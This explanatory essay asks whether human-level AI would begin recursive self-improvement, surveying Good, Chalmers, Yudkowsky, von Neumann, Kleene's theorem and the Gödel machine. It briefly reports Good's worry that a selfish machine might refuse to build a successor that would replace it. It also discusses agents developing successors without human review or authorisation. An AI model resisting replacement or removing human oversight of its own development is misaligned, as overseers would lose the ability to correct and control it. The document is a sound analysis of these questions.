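# Would human-level AI begin a new phase of recursive self-improvement?

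## What does it mean to say that self-improvement enters a new phase at human level?

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems help make better AI systems, which are in turn better at making the next ones. For most of the field's history, people did all the designing, and they still choose what to work on. Several writers expect a different kind of progress once AI reaches human parity, when AI systems can do AI research and engineering as well as the best human specialists.

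An AI with the same abilities as the researchers who built it could work out how its design functions, find a fault in it and build a better system. That system would be a better researcher than the humans, and it could repeat the process without waiting for them. The AI researchers Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel argue that the turning point comes because a system as capable as its designers could understand its own design. Others attribute it to the number and speed of AI systems doing research, or to the removal of people from the process.

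### Good's argument

The argument goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) imagined engineers who build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then one with that of a human baby, and then, for a little more money, a "baby Newton". They would educate it, teach it "its own construction" and ask it to design a larger and far more economical machine. Science would then develop explosively, far faster than it ever had before.

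Three years later, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) started from a stronger machine, one that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. He called it an ultraintelligent machine. Designing machines is "one of these intellectual activities", so this machine could design better machines than people can. Good argued that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which is rapid growth from about human ability to far beyond it, driven by AI improving AI.

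The ultraintelligent machine Good described in 1965 is by definition a better designer than anyone alive. A machine at human level would only match its designers, so it would add one more skilled engineer, which would not obviously start an intelligence explosion. Good partly answered this when discussing a remark by B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television that nobody had reason to build a machine with a man's intelligence, since it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that such a machine would be uneconomical, but he thought it "fairly probable" that anyone who could build it could build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost. He did not derive the factor of two, and he seems to have assumed that a brain can be made more intelligent by adding parts. In a 1962 note he had allowed that too many neurons might bring insuperable problems of organisation,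 though he preferred other explanations of why people are not cleverer.

The philosopher David Chalmers later spelled out the repetition that Good left implicit. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) summarises his argument: if an AI system can produce a slightly more capable one, and that one can do the same, then enough generations lead to superintelligence. The argument assumes that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design the next generation, an assumption Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis. Without it, capability could level off even if every generation improved on the last.

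### Whose level?

"Human-level" can refer to an average person, the best AI researchers or a whole research organisation, and how strong the argument is depends on which is meant.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) uses "artificial general intelligence" for a system that matches the median person on most cognitive tasks. The median person cannot design a neural network, so reaching that level would not by itself enable a machine to improve its own design. The first such system might still be able to do so, since Genewein and colleagues expect it to be superhuman at many tasks.

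Human parity is a higher bar in a narrower field, because the AI must match the best specialists at AI research but may be hopeless at much else. It could come early. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, think that AI research may well be automated before most other work, because it is mainly digital and has many clear measures of success. Economists use a similar standard that includes cost. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) define "R&D automatability" as the point when AI can autonomously make improvements at least equivalent to those of human researchers, at an equal cost. A system that matched a top researcher but cost a thousand times as much to run would reach human parity but not R&D automatability, and it would change very little.

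Nobody designs a present-day AI system alone, so "as capable as its designers" might mean as capable as each of them or as capable as all of them together. Frontier companies employ thousands of researchers, who specialise and check one another's work. An AI that equals any one researcher does not equal the company until many copies can work together about as well as the staff do. Genewein and colleagues place superintelligence higher still, at a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem. In their scheme, a system at expert level across a broad range of tasks falls between the median person and superintelligence.

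### Changing oneself and building a successor

Good worried that a selfish machine might refuse to design a better one, since the better one would replace it. He proposed letting the machine improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger. Definitions of recursive self-improvement still differ over whether a system modifies itself, by changing its own code, instructions or weights, or builds a separate successor. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) defines it as a process in which an AI system takes part in modifying itself, keeps the changes and uses the revised system for further improvement. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), by Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues at the safety organisation Apollo Research, uses the term for AI agents that can autonomously design and develop their own successors.

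The distinction becomes less clear if the changes go deep enough. Yampolskiy points out that a strong process of this kind would replace most of the source code from one generation to the next, which leaves it unclear what the "self" is. He half-seriously proposes the term "recursive source-code improvement" to avoid the problem. The critic Eryk Salvaggio raises a practical issue in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), arguing that a loop needs something to generate the signal that separates better versions from worse ones, and that automated signals of this sort are much better for some tasks than for others.

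A program can modify itself without improving. A computer virus that rewrites its code to escape detection, for example, keeps the same underlying algorithm. Yampolskiy contrasts this with weak self-improvement, in which a program optimises within a fixed method. A genetic algorithm, for instance, breeds and selects better settings against a fixed measure of success, but its breeding procedure doesn't change. Gains of this kind run out. In his illustration, a program that speeds up other programs is applied to its own code, and might gain 20% on the first pass, 3% on the second, and nothing after a few more.

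Recursive improvement in his sense requires a system that "gets better at getting better" by repeatedly replacing the method it uses to improve. In 2015 he knew of no working example. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) restates his levels for current systems and finds no deployed system that has convincingly reached this level.

Yampolskiy's definition is demanding in two ways. He excludes improvement that comes from buying more memory or faster processors, because he holds that it doesn't make the system better at improving itself. This would exclude the growth of Good's machine through new equipment, even though the machine might well have become a better designer as it grew. He also says that a truly recursive system escapes diminishing returns in theory, which settles by definition a question that should be investigated. If an AI built a better researcher, which built a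 slightly better one, with smaller gains each time, that would surely be an interesting case of recursion even if the gains eventually stopped. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) has a more usable test. A system shows "recursive gain" if the successor it helps to build needs less work for the next improvement of similar size, or gets a bigger improvement from the same resources. The process counts as recursive self-improvement only if such gains continue from one system to the next.

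Much of what is called self-improvement today is more modest. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) finds the term applied to models that revise their own answers, models that train on data they generated, agents that rewrite their own code, and systems that carry out AI research. Revising an answer does not change the model. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) calls such a revision local improvement and reserves "recursive development" for changes to the procedures that produce later updates.

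### What there is to improve

Good's engineers were to teach the machine its own construction. For a present-day language model that covers several very different objects.

The bottom layer consists of the chips and the low-level code that controls how they do arithmetic. Improving either one makes the same computation faster or cheaper. Genewein and colleagues estimate that hardware improvements multiply the amount of computing per dollar by about 1.5 each year. New chips can't be used until factories produce them, whereas new low-level code can be used almost immediately.

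The training pipeline is the code, data, tasks and reward signals that produce the model. Typically, a network first learns to predict the text in an enormous collection. It then attempts tasks such as mathematics problems. A program checks the answers, and further training makes the kinds of attempt that succeeded more likely. According to Pistillo and colleagues, AI agents already write research code, generate and filter training data, and supply reward signals. Large training runs can take three months or more.

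A network's architecture specifies how many layers it has, how they connect and what arithmetic each performs. Most language models use some variant of the transformer, which processes each word using the words around it. Engineers write the architecture in comparatively little code, but changing it substantially usually means training a new model.

The weights are the billions of numbers in the network that are set during training rather than written by a person. They hold most of what the model has learned. Genewein and colleagues say a distinctive property of AI is that "we know its full algorithmic description". This is true in the sense that anyone with the files can copy the system and run it, but it does not mean anyone can say what a particular group of weights contributes. Good anticipated this problem. He expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain vast artificial neural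 circuitry and to learn by reinforcement, and he had noted in 1962 that people tend to credit a machine with judgement when its designers do not fully understand the logic of its decision.

The scaffold is the program around the model that gives it instructions, tools and memory. It consists of ordinary code and prose, and a model can edit it and run the new version within minutes. Self-modification in the strict sense is therefore easiest in the scaffold, since changes to the pipeline or the architecture mostly take effect through a successor.

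### What would be new about the phase

Perhaps the simplest meaning is a change in who does AI research, from people to AI. Pistillo and colleagues divide this research into execution, review and decision-making, and describe a scale of automation from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). The handover is complete when agents develop their successors with no human direction, execution, review or authorisation. It is gradual, and on their account it has gone furthest in execution and least far in decision-making. AI's ability to do the work does not guarantee the handover because, as Cunningham and colleagues note, slow adoption or regulation could keep people in research jobs that AI could do.

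The rate of progress can jump without a change in the form of growth. Suppose the efficiency of AI software doubles every twelve months, and then every three months once AI takes over the research. Progress is then four times as fast, but still exponential.

A change in the law of growth would mean that the pace of growth rises with the level reached. Suppose that one doubling takes twelve months and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. Infinitely many doublings would then fit into two years. Mathematicians call such growth hyperbolic. Genewein and colleagues add that in natural, finite systems, frictions typically slow it far earlier. Cunningham and colleagues reserve "intelligence explosion" for growth to infinity in finite time. They use a milder term, "self-sustaining acceleration", for AI progress that keeps speeding up with no growth in human researchers or computing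 power. Chan and colleagues call it an intelligence explosion when AI compresses years of progress into months or less. A burst that did this and then settled down to a steady pace would meet their definition but not Cunningham and colleagues'.

These changes need not happen together. If AI researchers replaced human ones at the same cost, in the same numbers and at the same speed, AI would take over all the work, but the growth curve need not change. In the example of the fourfold speed-up, AI takes over the work and the rate jumps, but the law of growth stays the same. The law could also change while people are still doing research. Self-sustaining acceleration requires only that the number of human researchers stay fixed, so it could begin before AI reached human parity, and the curve might then show no kink at parity.

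Faster progress also doesn't prove that AI systems are getting better at improving AI. *From Grind to Grasp* observes that progress can speed up in calendar time even while each further improvement takes more work, if enough extra contributors work in parallel and share their results.

Good inferred a change in how growth proceeds from a change in who does the work, and Cunningham and colleagues identify his word "unquestionably" as the weak point. Machines that design machines may find good ideas increasingly hard to come by, or may have to wait for computing power or data. Growth would accelerate only if each gain in ability sped up research by more than the growing difficulty of the problems slowed it down, and the definition of human parity does not imply that it would.

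## Why would a human-level AI be able to understand its own design?

A human-level AI should be able to understand its own design because people designed it. If a person can understand a machine, an AI with all of that person's abilities should be able to understand it too, even when that machine is the AI itself. Loosemore and Goertzel based their case for an intelligence explosion on this argument. They had in mind a kind of self-understanding in which the AI knows how its design produces its abilities, well enough to predict what a change to the design would do.

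### Loosemore and Goertzel's argument

Loosemore and Goertzel wrote *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (2011) in reply to the futurist Anders Sandberg, who had listed factors that might limit how fast an intelligence could amplify itself, such as investment, slow experiments and the complexity of software. Before turning to his list, they specified the kind of system that could start an explosion. They named "one absolute prerequisite": the system, an artificial general intelligence (AGI), has to be clever enough to work out how its own design functions. Their reason for expecting this takes up one sentence of the article. Unpacked, it has four steps:

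1. People designed the AI system. (Loosemore and Goertzel leave this unstated.)
2. Some people understand the design.
3. An AI with the full range of human abilities can understand whatever people can understand.
4. So the AI can understand its own design and improve it.

The third step is vague about how intelligent the AI must be. Most people have every general form of human intelligence and still couldn't follow a technical paper on training neural networks. Loosemore and Goertzel wrote that a system just clever enough to be a "general household factotum" would meet the bare minimum for AGI but might be no use in an AI laboratory. If only such systems existed, they argued, there would be "just growth as usual", because progress would still depend on how deeply and quickly people can think. They therefore restricted the argument to a system that can think analytically and imaginatively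 about improving intelligent systems and can compete with the best human intellects, a level close to human parity.

This restriction also weakens their claim that self-understanding follows from the definition of AGI, because the household system fits the minimum definition and may lack self-understanding. Their argument depends instead on the added requirement that the system be a good AI researcher, which comes close to assuming the fourth step. The preface to *Artificial General Intelligence*, a collection that Goertzel edited with Cassio Pennachin, similarly includes "a reasonable degree of self-understanding" in the meaning of the term. The revised article that Eden, Moor and colleagues published in *Singularity Hypotheses* (2012) states the prerequisite without appealing to the definition. That version seems more careful, since it leaves open whether a human-level system would meet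 the prerequisite.

Loosemore and Goertzel dated the intelligence explosion from the moment when a sufficiently qualified AGI "turns up for work" at an AI laboratory. They counted everything before that, including the system's own development and training, as build-up, because they wanted to separate whether anyone can build such a system from what would happen next. Human parity therefore begins a new phase by definition. A laboratory that hands over its research to AI piece by piece might never have a single day when such a system starts work. They were interested in a rise to roughly 100 or 1,000 times human intelligence, and would have counted one that took a century as an explosion.

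### Brains and programs

People have the full range of human abilities but have not redesigned their own brains. Anyone who expects a human-level AI to redesign itself must explain why its position is different. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had worked on an answer for years before Loosemore and Goertzel wrote.

In a mailing-list message, Yudkowsky (1999) said he had invented the term "seed AI" for an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite both the code and its architecture. It would redesign itself to be more intelligent, use the extra intelligence to redesign itself again, and continue until it reached the limits of its hardware or could invent the nanotechnology to build more. His correspondent Rob Harris asked how anyone would make a program "understand", and what the word meant. Yudkowsky referred him to a longer document.

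*Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) defines a seed AI as one designed for self-understanding, self-modification and recursive self-improvement, and contrasts it with the brain, which evolved. Natural selection favours a change only if it helps straight away, so it almost never produces two changes that help together but do harm separately, whereas programmers make coordinated changes all the time. The paper illustrates this limit on evolution with the genetic code, in which 64 three-letter combinations specify only 20 amino acids and a stop signal. Reassigning a spare combination to a new amino acid would widen the range of possible proteins, but it would also ruin nearly everything in the organism that depended on the old meaning, unless millions of other changes happened at once. Similarly, most of the brain's machinery evolved before anything like deliberate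 planning existed, and it is poorly suited to planned revision.

Brains are also hard to inspect from the inside, because people can think about their thoughts but can't perceive their individual neurons. Yudkowsky noted that a person can remember a birthday party but not the hippocampus encoding the memory.

A program can make a complete copy of itself, change the copy and run it beside the original, which no brain surgeon can do with a brain. A commenter on *Draft of Muehlhauser and Salamon, Intelligence Explosion* suggested that an AI that saved occasional snapshots of itself and replayed its inputs could reconstruct any past state and find where its reasoning went wrong. It could also keep a set of puzzles with known answers and test every edited copy on them.

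Almost any software can be copied, saved and tested, but how easily its design can be understood depends on how people built it. Yudkowsky pictured programmers assembling a mind from parts with known purposes, whereas present-day networks get their weights from training.

Yudkowsky also gave a more useful answer to Harris's question by separating four grades of understanding. At the lowest, a program can speed up code without changing the algorithm, as an optimising compiler does when it translates a programmer's code into instructions for the chip. At the second, the AI recognises that two different pieces of code serve the same purpose. At the third, it can connect a measure of useful thinking, such as how fast it retrieves a concept, to the algorithm responsible, and can then invent and test alternatives. At the highest, it can trace the idea of intelligence through its own thinking all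 the way down to its source code. Even then, he said, it might not invent anything better than what the programmers had already written.

He also treated the AI's own code like any other complex system, which a weak AI would struggle with and a strong one would presumably master. This supports the third of Loosemore and Goertzel's steps. Yudkowsky had given a version of their reasoning nine years earlier. He thought it "the height of biological chauvinism" to hold that people could bring an AI to roughly human intelligence but that the AI could never master the programming problem they had just solved.

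### Does anyone understand the whole design?

The futurist Peter Bishop disputed the second step in a reply printed with the 2012 version of Loosemore and Goertzel's article. He pointed out that people do not understand their own design, and may still not understand it after creating an AGI, because the AGI might work quite differently. Creating something therefore doesn't prove that its creator understands it. As an example, he claimed it is "literally impossible" to understand why neural networks make the judgements they do. The objection doesn't require so strong a claim. If engineers got part of a system to work by trial and error, the second step fails for that part, whether or not someone could explain it later.

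A defender of the argument could reply that engineers rarely understand everything they use. A participant in the forum discussion *The first AI probably won't be very smart* (2014) gave the example of someone who builds racing-car engines without knowing the quantum physics behind the strength of the metals. The participant would rather drive that person's car than one with an engine designed by physicists and chemists. Similarly, AI researchers can improve a network while knowing little about how it works inside. An AI that matched them would have the same partial knowledge and could make the same kinds of improvement.

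I think this rescues most of the argument, but what it rescues is practical competence.

 An AI could have that without being able to explain how its own abilities arise.

Even where people understand every part of a system, the knowledge may be spread over thousands of specialists, with no one understanding the whole. One person knows the chips, another the low-level code, another the preparation of training data. An AI that matched any one of these people would understand only one part of itself. Loosemore and Goertzel had reason to notice this, because they expected large teams to build the first AGI and dismissed the "Bruce Wayne" scenario, in which a lone inventor builds it in a shed.

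Copying offers a way round the problem. Loosemore and Goertzel argued that if one AGI became a world expert in some field, its owners could clone it to create an instant community of collaborating experts. The clones would all start with the same expertise, so some would have to learn other specialities, unless a single system could master them all. Bishop also expected AGIs to work in teams. On this view, a research organisation staffed by AI systems would understand the design collectively, and no member would need to understand all of it, just as no employee of a human laboratory needs to.

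### Reading a design and improving it

Someone can have a full description of a system without knowing which changes would improve it. The opening post of *The first AI probably won't be very smart* compares an AI reading its source code with a person reading their own genome. In 2014 anyone could have their genome sequenced for a few thousand dollars, but nobody had used the results to start an intelligence explosion.

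One participant objected to the comparison, saying that DNA is the source code of "the robot that builds your brain" rather than of the brain itself, so it is a poor guide to the brain's algorithms. The same participant thought the important difference was that an AI could probably change its own program, while people will probably never be able to edit their brains so directly. Another pointed out that biologists find DNA almost unreadable compared with code that people write. This participant added that it would take years to tell whether changing a few letters of DNA had produced a more intelligent person, while a programmer can often test a fix almost at once.

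The last reply is probably the best, though it applies unevenly to present-day AI, since a new scaffold is much quicker to test than a newly trained model. Quick testing also makes self-understanding less important. A system that can test thousands of changes cheaply does not need to predict which one will work, so long as it can reliably recognise an improvement. Understanding matters more when each test is slow or expensive, because a good prediction then avoids a lot of waste.

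### From equalling the designers to surpassing them

Suppose an AI is as able as its designers and understands itself as well as they do. It could then presumably do what they did and build another system at the same level.

The Future of Life Institute's *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?* avoids this question by starting from a model that outperforms a company's top researchers. Loosemore and Goertzel started from a human-level AGI. They thought it could work more directly with programming tools than a person can, including programs that prove code correct, and would therefore improve its software well beyond what people had managed. If the software was still too complex, they thought the AGI could instead look for hardware that ran the same software a thousand times faster.

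This fallback conflicts with their "absolute prerequisite", because an AI that moved to faster chips would have to understand chips but not its own mind. The plan also depends on hardware experiments, which may be slow. Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2013) objects that slow experiments are likely to be an important limit on how fast an AGI can become more powerful. Loosemore and Goertzel had answered that companies complain about the cost and scarcity of researchers, not about nature being too slow. They thought it would be a strange coincidence if research had reached the limits of talent and experimental speed at the same time. Their argument is a fair reason to expect that extra researchers would help today, but it gives little basis for estimating how much they would achieve before experiments became the main constraint.

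Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, dealt with the step from equal to better explicitly. He distinguished three levels. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average person, which is a lower standard than human parity. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent person. "AI++", or superintelligence, is as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument runs:

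1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Every premise includes the condition "absent defeaters". Chalmers defined defeaters as anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a war or a decision to halt the research.

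He gave two main reasons for the first premise. The first is that the brain is a machine, and people should eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so human designers ought to be able to do it faster.

The second premise depends on the method that produces the AI. Chalmers called a method extendible if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence but isn't extendible, because people can't have more intelligent children by getting better at it. Brain simulation has the same limitation, because beyond a certain point a more accurate simulation only copies the same mind more faithfully. Machine learning looks more promising. If it produced a human-level system, engineers could probably improve the learning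 algorithm or extend the training. Chalmers thought the same of direct programming and artificial evolution, and he expected that even a simulated brain would help people find an extendible method.

Given Chalmers's definition, the argument depends almost entirely on whether the first human-level AI comes from an extendible method. Chalmers found two possible objections not very plausible: that human intelligence is at or near a maximum, and that people's ability to create intelligence runs out at exactly their own level. Human level does seem an odd place for a general limit. But extending a method may also take great resources. Past improvements to a learning algorithm are evidence that more are possible, but they don't show how large the next one will be.

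The AI need not do anything at this step. Chalmers wrote that "we" will have the capacity to extend the method, and human engineers could produce AI+ while the human-level system did unrelated work. If the engineers understand the method well enough to do that, it is less clear what the AI's own understanding adds.

The third premise makes the process recursive. If the designers are AI₀ and their first greater-than-human system is AI₁, then AI₁ is a better designer than AI₀ and can create AI₂, a system better than any AI₀ could create. AI₂ can then create a better system still, and so on. This process reaches superintelligence only if design ability keeps pace with intelligence, which is the proportionality thesis. For example, if people score 100 on some suitable scale and can build a system that scores 110, that system must be able to build one that scores at least 121. At 10% per generation,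 it would take 49 generations to exceed 100 times the human score.

Chalmers regarded diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious structural obstacle. If a 10% gain led to a 5% gain, then 2.5%, and so on, even endless generations would end only about 21% above the starting level. He replied that small differences in design ability can have enormous effects. His example was Turing, who helped create the computer, while an average person of his time designed nothing of comparable importance. The example is suggestive, but it concerns one unsolved problem, and the same advantage might help less with later ones. A search by small improvements might also get stuck at a design that no small change makes better. Chalmers answered that systems can vary in very many ways, and that a designer can move straight to a very different design without trying every one in between.

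### Design ability without self-understanding

The sequence begins with people, who do not understand how their own brains produce intelligence. If they can still build AI₁, then understanding oneself is not a general requirement for building something more intelligent than oneself. Each system does need to be able to design the next one.

Chalmers made this clearer by restating the argument without the word "intelligence". It needs only a "self-amplifying" capacity, which a system can use to create others with more of it, and where each increase brings a proportionate increase in the ability to create such systems. Programming ability is one of his candidates. People might create a better programmer than themselves, which might create a better one still. Other abilities would also increase if they were correlated with programming ability, though Chalmers left open how many would. Improvement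 could continue this way even if each system knew its successor's design in detail and its own only vaguely.

In practice, an AI's knowledge of how to design AI systems would overlap with its knowledge of its own design. If each successor closely resembled its predecessor, an AI that was good at designing successors would learn a lot about itself in the process, which might be useful. It might also find its own design the most convenient one to study. The research organisation Forethought, in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), describes the relevant systems simply as ones that could handle the entire development cycle, from formulating research questions to testing and refining new AI systems.

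An AI might become good at designing AI before it reaches human-level intelligence in general. Yudkowsky thought an AI could start improving on its programmers' work well before it matched them overall. Optimising compilers already beat people at most low-level code, because they work faster and never get bored. He compared human programmers to blind painters because they lack a sense adapted to code, and suggested that an AI with such a sense might program better than people while remaining less intelligent in general. Chalmers agreed that the recursion could in principle start from a system far below human level, provided it could improve itself or design something better. He added that it is not obvious any such system will exist, and that people are still the clearest example of a designer that could start the process.

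## Is there a minimum complexity below which a system cannot improve itself?

Chalmers allowed that a system far below human level might start the recursion if it could design something better than itself. The mathematician John von Neumann had asked a similar question about machines that build other machines, in 1949 lectures that appear in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (von Neumann, 1966). He concluded that such machines have a "critical size", below which they can only build simpler ones. Later writers have looked for a similar threshold for self-improving software, and some put it close to human ability.

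### Von Neumann's critical size

Von Neumann started from two observations that seem obvious but contradict each other. The first is that machines seem able to build only things simpler than themselves, because a machine that builds another must contain a full description of the product and rules for doing the work. A machine tool, for example, is more complicated than the parts it makes. The second is that living things produce others as complicated as themselves, and over the course of evolution simple organisms have had far more complicated descendants.

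Von Neumann suggested that automata with fewer than some minimum number of parts can only build automata simpler than themselves. Above that minimum, they can build others that are equally complicated or more so, and with the right arrangement the process "can become explosive". He guessed that the minimum was in the millions for machines made from one or two dozen kinds of simple part. He admitted that he had no good estimate and no way to measure complication, by which he meant how difficult and involved a machine's operations are. He counted parts only as a crude substitute.

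To show that a machine can produce its equal, he described one. It floats among an unlimited supply of parts, such as girders, switches, contracting "muscles" and devices that weld and cut. It carries a description, which is a chain of parts that encodes building instructions in the way a punched tape does. The rest of the machine has three components:

- The constructor reads a description and builds whatever machine it specifies, using up the description in the process.
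- The copier turns one description into two identical ones.
- The controller makes the copier duplicate the description and then makes the constructor build a machine from one copy. It attaches the other copy to the new machine and cuts both loose.

Now suppose the description specifies a constructor, a copier and a controller. The machine builds all three and attaches a description of them. The offspring is identical to its parent and can repeat the process.

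Von Neumann's design avoids the infinite regress that self-reproduction seems to invite. If a machine had to contain a complete description of itself, that description would have to include a description of the description, and so on. In his design, the description covers only the three components. The constructor follows it as instructions, while the copier duplicates it for the offspring as a string of symbols, without interpreting it, so the description never has to describe itself. He also denied that his reasoning was circular, because he had defined the components to work with any description and only afterwards chose one that specified them.

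The same design can produce offspring more complicated than the parent. If the description also specifies a fourth component, which the parent lacks, the offspring will have all four and pass them on. According to *From Idea to Reality*, von Neumann wanted self-reproducing machines that could also do useful work and take on more complex tasks as they evolved. This led him to a constructor that could build anything.

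But the parent doesn't invent the fourth component. Somebody has to add it to the description, or a random change has to produce it. Von Neumann expected most random changes to be lethal, since damage to the original three components usually leaves the machine or its offspring sterile. His design explains how a machine could pass on an improvement but not how it could find one. He listed progress toward more efficient automata as a separate question, and thought it needed a clearer definition of efficiency.

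His estimate of the critical size also reflects his requirement for a universal constructor. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) note in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* that later researchers found much simpler self-reproducing patterns by dropping that requirement.

### A program that prints its own text

In software, a complete self-description can be tiny. This line in the programming language Python prints itself exactly:

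`c = 'c = %r; print(c %% c)'; print(c % c)`

The program stores the text between the quotation marks as c, which is a template for the whole line. The final instruction replaces %r with a quoted copy of the template and turns the doubled percent sign into a single one. Like von Neumann's machine, the program uses one string both as instructions and as something to copy. It is 41 characters long, but it needs a far larger program, the Python interpreter, to run.

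The logician Stephen Kleene had proved a much more general result in 1938. By his second recursion theorem, for any procedure f that accepts the text of a program and always returns the text of a program, there is some program e that behaves exactly like f(e), the program f returns when given e. If, for example, f turns any text into a program that prints that text, then e behaves like a program that prints e, so e prints itself. In effect, a programmer can write any program as though it already had its own source code.

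To construct e, first define for any program u a program d(u) that runs u on u's own text and then runs the output as a program. Let v be a program that takes any text u and returns f(d(u)), and let e = d(v). Running e means running v on its own text, which returns f(d(v)), and then running the result. Since d(v) is e, this is the same as running f(e).

### The introspection threshold

Zhang and colleagues apply Kleene's theorem to a procedure with three stages. A simulator runs a program for at most T steps and records what happens. An evaluator scores the record, and a modifier uses the score to write a changed version of the program. By the theorem, some program runs this whole procedure on itself and outputs a modified successor, which can then do the same. The simulation must stop after T steps because the theorem only covers procedures that always finish, and an unlimited simulation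 might not.

They call this capacity introspection, meaning that a program runs and assesses a copy of itself, not that a model reports its internal states. Their central conjecture is that a system can sustain recursive self-modification without human help only if it starts with a structure of this kind. They use the term "introspection threshold" for the point at which a system acquires that structure. Crossing it would not guarantee better performance, which would still depend on the evaluator and the modifier.

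They do prove several things about programs with this structure, including that such a program can reach any program text through a finite series of modifications and can rewrite even the parts that do the modifying. But this does not show that the program can identify an improvement, because the proof uses an evaluator that accepts everything. The modifier goes through every possible text in order of length until it has stored the desired program, then installs it.

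Another theorem concerns whether the structure is necessary. Suppose a system can determine and carry out any edit to any part of itself, without being given its own code. If the edit changes nothing, the system must output its own complete text. A finite text can't contain a full copy of itself along with anything else, so the system must store a more compact description and a way to expand it.

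The condition that nobody supplies the code excludes a very common case. An ordinary program can often read its own file from disk, and an AI agent could read its scaffold the same way. Zhang and colleagues accept that such a system doesn't need the special structure but place it below the threshold because it depends on outside help. By that standard, an AI that was an excellent researcher, and whose employer gave it access to its own code and weights, would fall below the threshold however much it improved them. They also exclude blind mutation, although mutation and natural selection produced human beings.

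They also prove that whether a program is an improvement is undecidable in general. By Rice's theorem, no procedure can determine for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Some programs perform better than the current version and others don't, so no evaluator can judge every possible successor correctly.

An AI system could adopt only the changes it knows how to test, without having to judge every possible successor. Similarly, programmers routinely prove that particular programs will stop, even though no general method can tell whether an arbitrary program will. Zhang and colleagues themselves restrict the evaluator to behaviour within T steps, so that it can always produce a result. Yampolskiy adds that Rice's theorem concerns arbitrary programs, and that designers can avoid the problem with programs they wrote for a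 specific purpose. He thinks other difficulties remain. A new version might be better at chess and worse at poker, which makes it unclear whether it is an improvement, and nobody has worked out how a system could test for intelligence above its own level.

Zhang and colleagues judge that present language models have only "quasi-introspection", meaning partial and unreliable knowledge of themselves. They present this as an assessment that draws on experiments in which models predict their own behaviour or look for their own errors, not as a consequence of the theorems. They say the likely obstacles include a model's inability to read its own weights while it runs, and the size of those weights, which far exceeds the amount of text the model can process at once.

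They also argue that a model could only describe its weights approximately, because weights are numbers and not symbols. This seems doubtful for a model on a digital computer, where the weights are a finite file that anyone with access can copy exactly. An agent with access could run a second copy of its model, give it test problems and examine the results, which is close to the self-simulation in the formal construction. The obstacles would be permission and computing power, and the agent might still not understand what the numbers meant.

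### Improvement by proof

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber designed the Gödel machine, a system that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will help. Zhang and colleagues describe it as starting with a program that works on ordinary problems, another that searches for proofs, and axioms describing its hardware, environment, starting state and possible rewards.

The search program goes through possible proofs in a systematic order, looking for one that the machine can expect more total reward from making a particular rewrite at a stated time than from continuing to search. If it finds such a proof before that time, the machine makes the rewrite, which may replace any of its software, including the search program.

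This comparison is demanding because continuing to search includes the chance of finding something better later. A rewrite that helped now but ruled out a much better one next week would fail. Schmidhuber could therefore prove that every rewrite the machine makes is globally optimal, if its axioms are consistent and its goal is formally defined. Zhang and colleagues show that their own construction becomes equivalent to a Gödel machine, and inherits the guarantee, if the evaluator accepts only changes that come with such a proof. They concede that the guarantee is lost if the evaluator only observes T steps of behaviour.

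Yampolskiy classes the Gödel machine, which must prove that a change is beneficial before making it, with brute-force searches that are optimal in theory but computationally infeasible. Many useful changes may also have no proof that anyone could find. A researcher with an idea for a better training method usually trains a model and measures the result, rather than deriving the method's success from axioms. Löb's theorem also implies that a consistent, sufficiently powerful formal system can't prove its own soundness, which makes it hard for a machine to certify a successor that reasons by the same rules. Practical systems such as the Darwin Gödel Machine test their changes on benchmarks instead of requiring proof.

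A Gödel machine could start with very little intelligence, because searching through proofs in order is mechanical. But it would probably search for an impractically long time before changing itself at all. More ability would shorten the search, but nothing in the design implies that the search becomes practical at human level.

### A universal level of learning

Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, asked whether there is a level of learning ability at which a program can improve itself without limit, and whether people have reached it. He called this ability universality, by analogy with computers. Even a very simple computer can be universal, meaning that it can run any program that another computer can, given enough time and memory.

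Building a human-level AI would not settle this question. If people can create their equal, that AI can create its equal too, but it doesn't follow that either can keep improving. Hall also distinguished universality from speed. He predicted from the growth of computing power that ten years after the first human-level AI, the same software would run 1,000 times as fast as a person at the same cost. It could read a book in a second, but it might still be unable to learn anything that it couldn't have learned slowly.

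For half a century, researchers built programs that learned for a while and then stalled, and critics called the hope of unlimited self-improvement the "bootstrap fallacy". Douglas Lenat's programs AM and Eurisko came closest to the kind of learning researchers wanted, but they stalled too. Hall also observed that chimpanzees learn a great deal but will never build an AI as intelligent as a chimpanzee, and that individual people seem to reach a plateau as well. A more theoretical objection is that every learner needs built-in assumptions about which patterns to look for. Stronger assumptions make learning faster but restrict what the system can learn.

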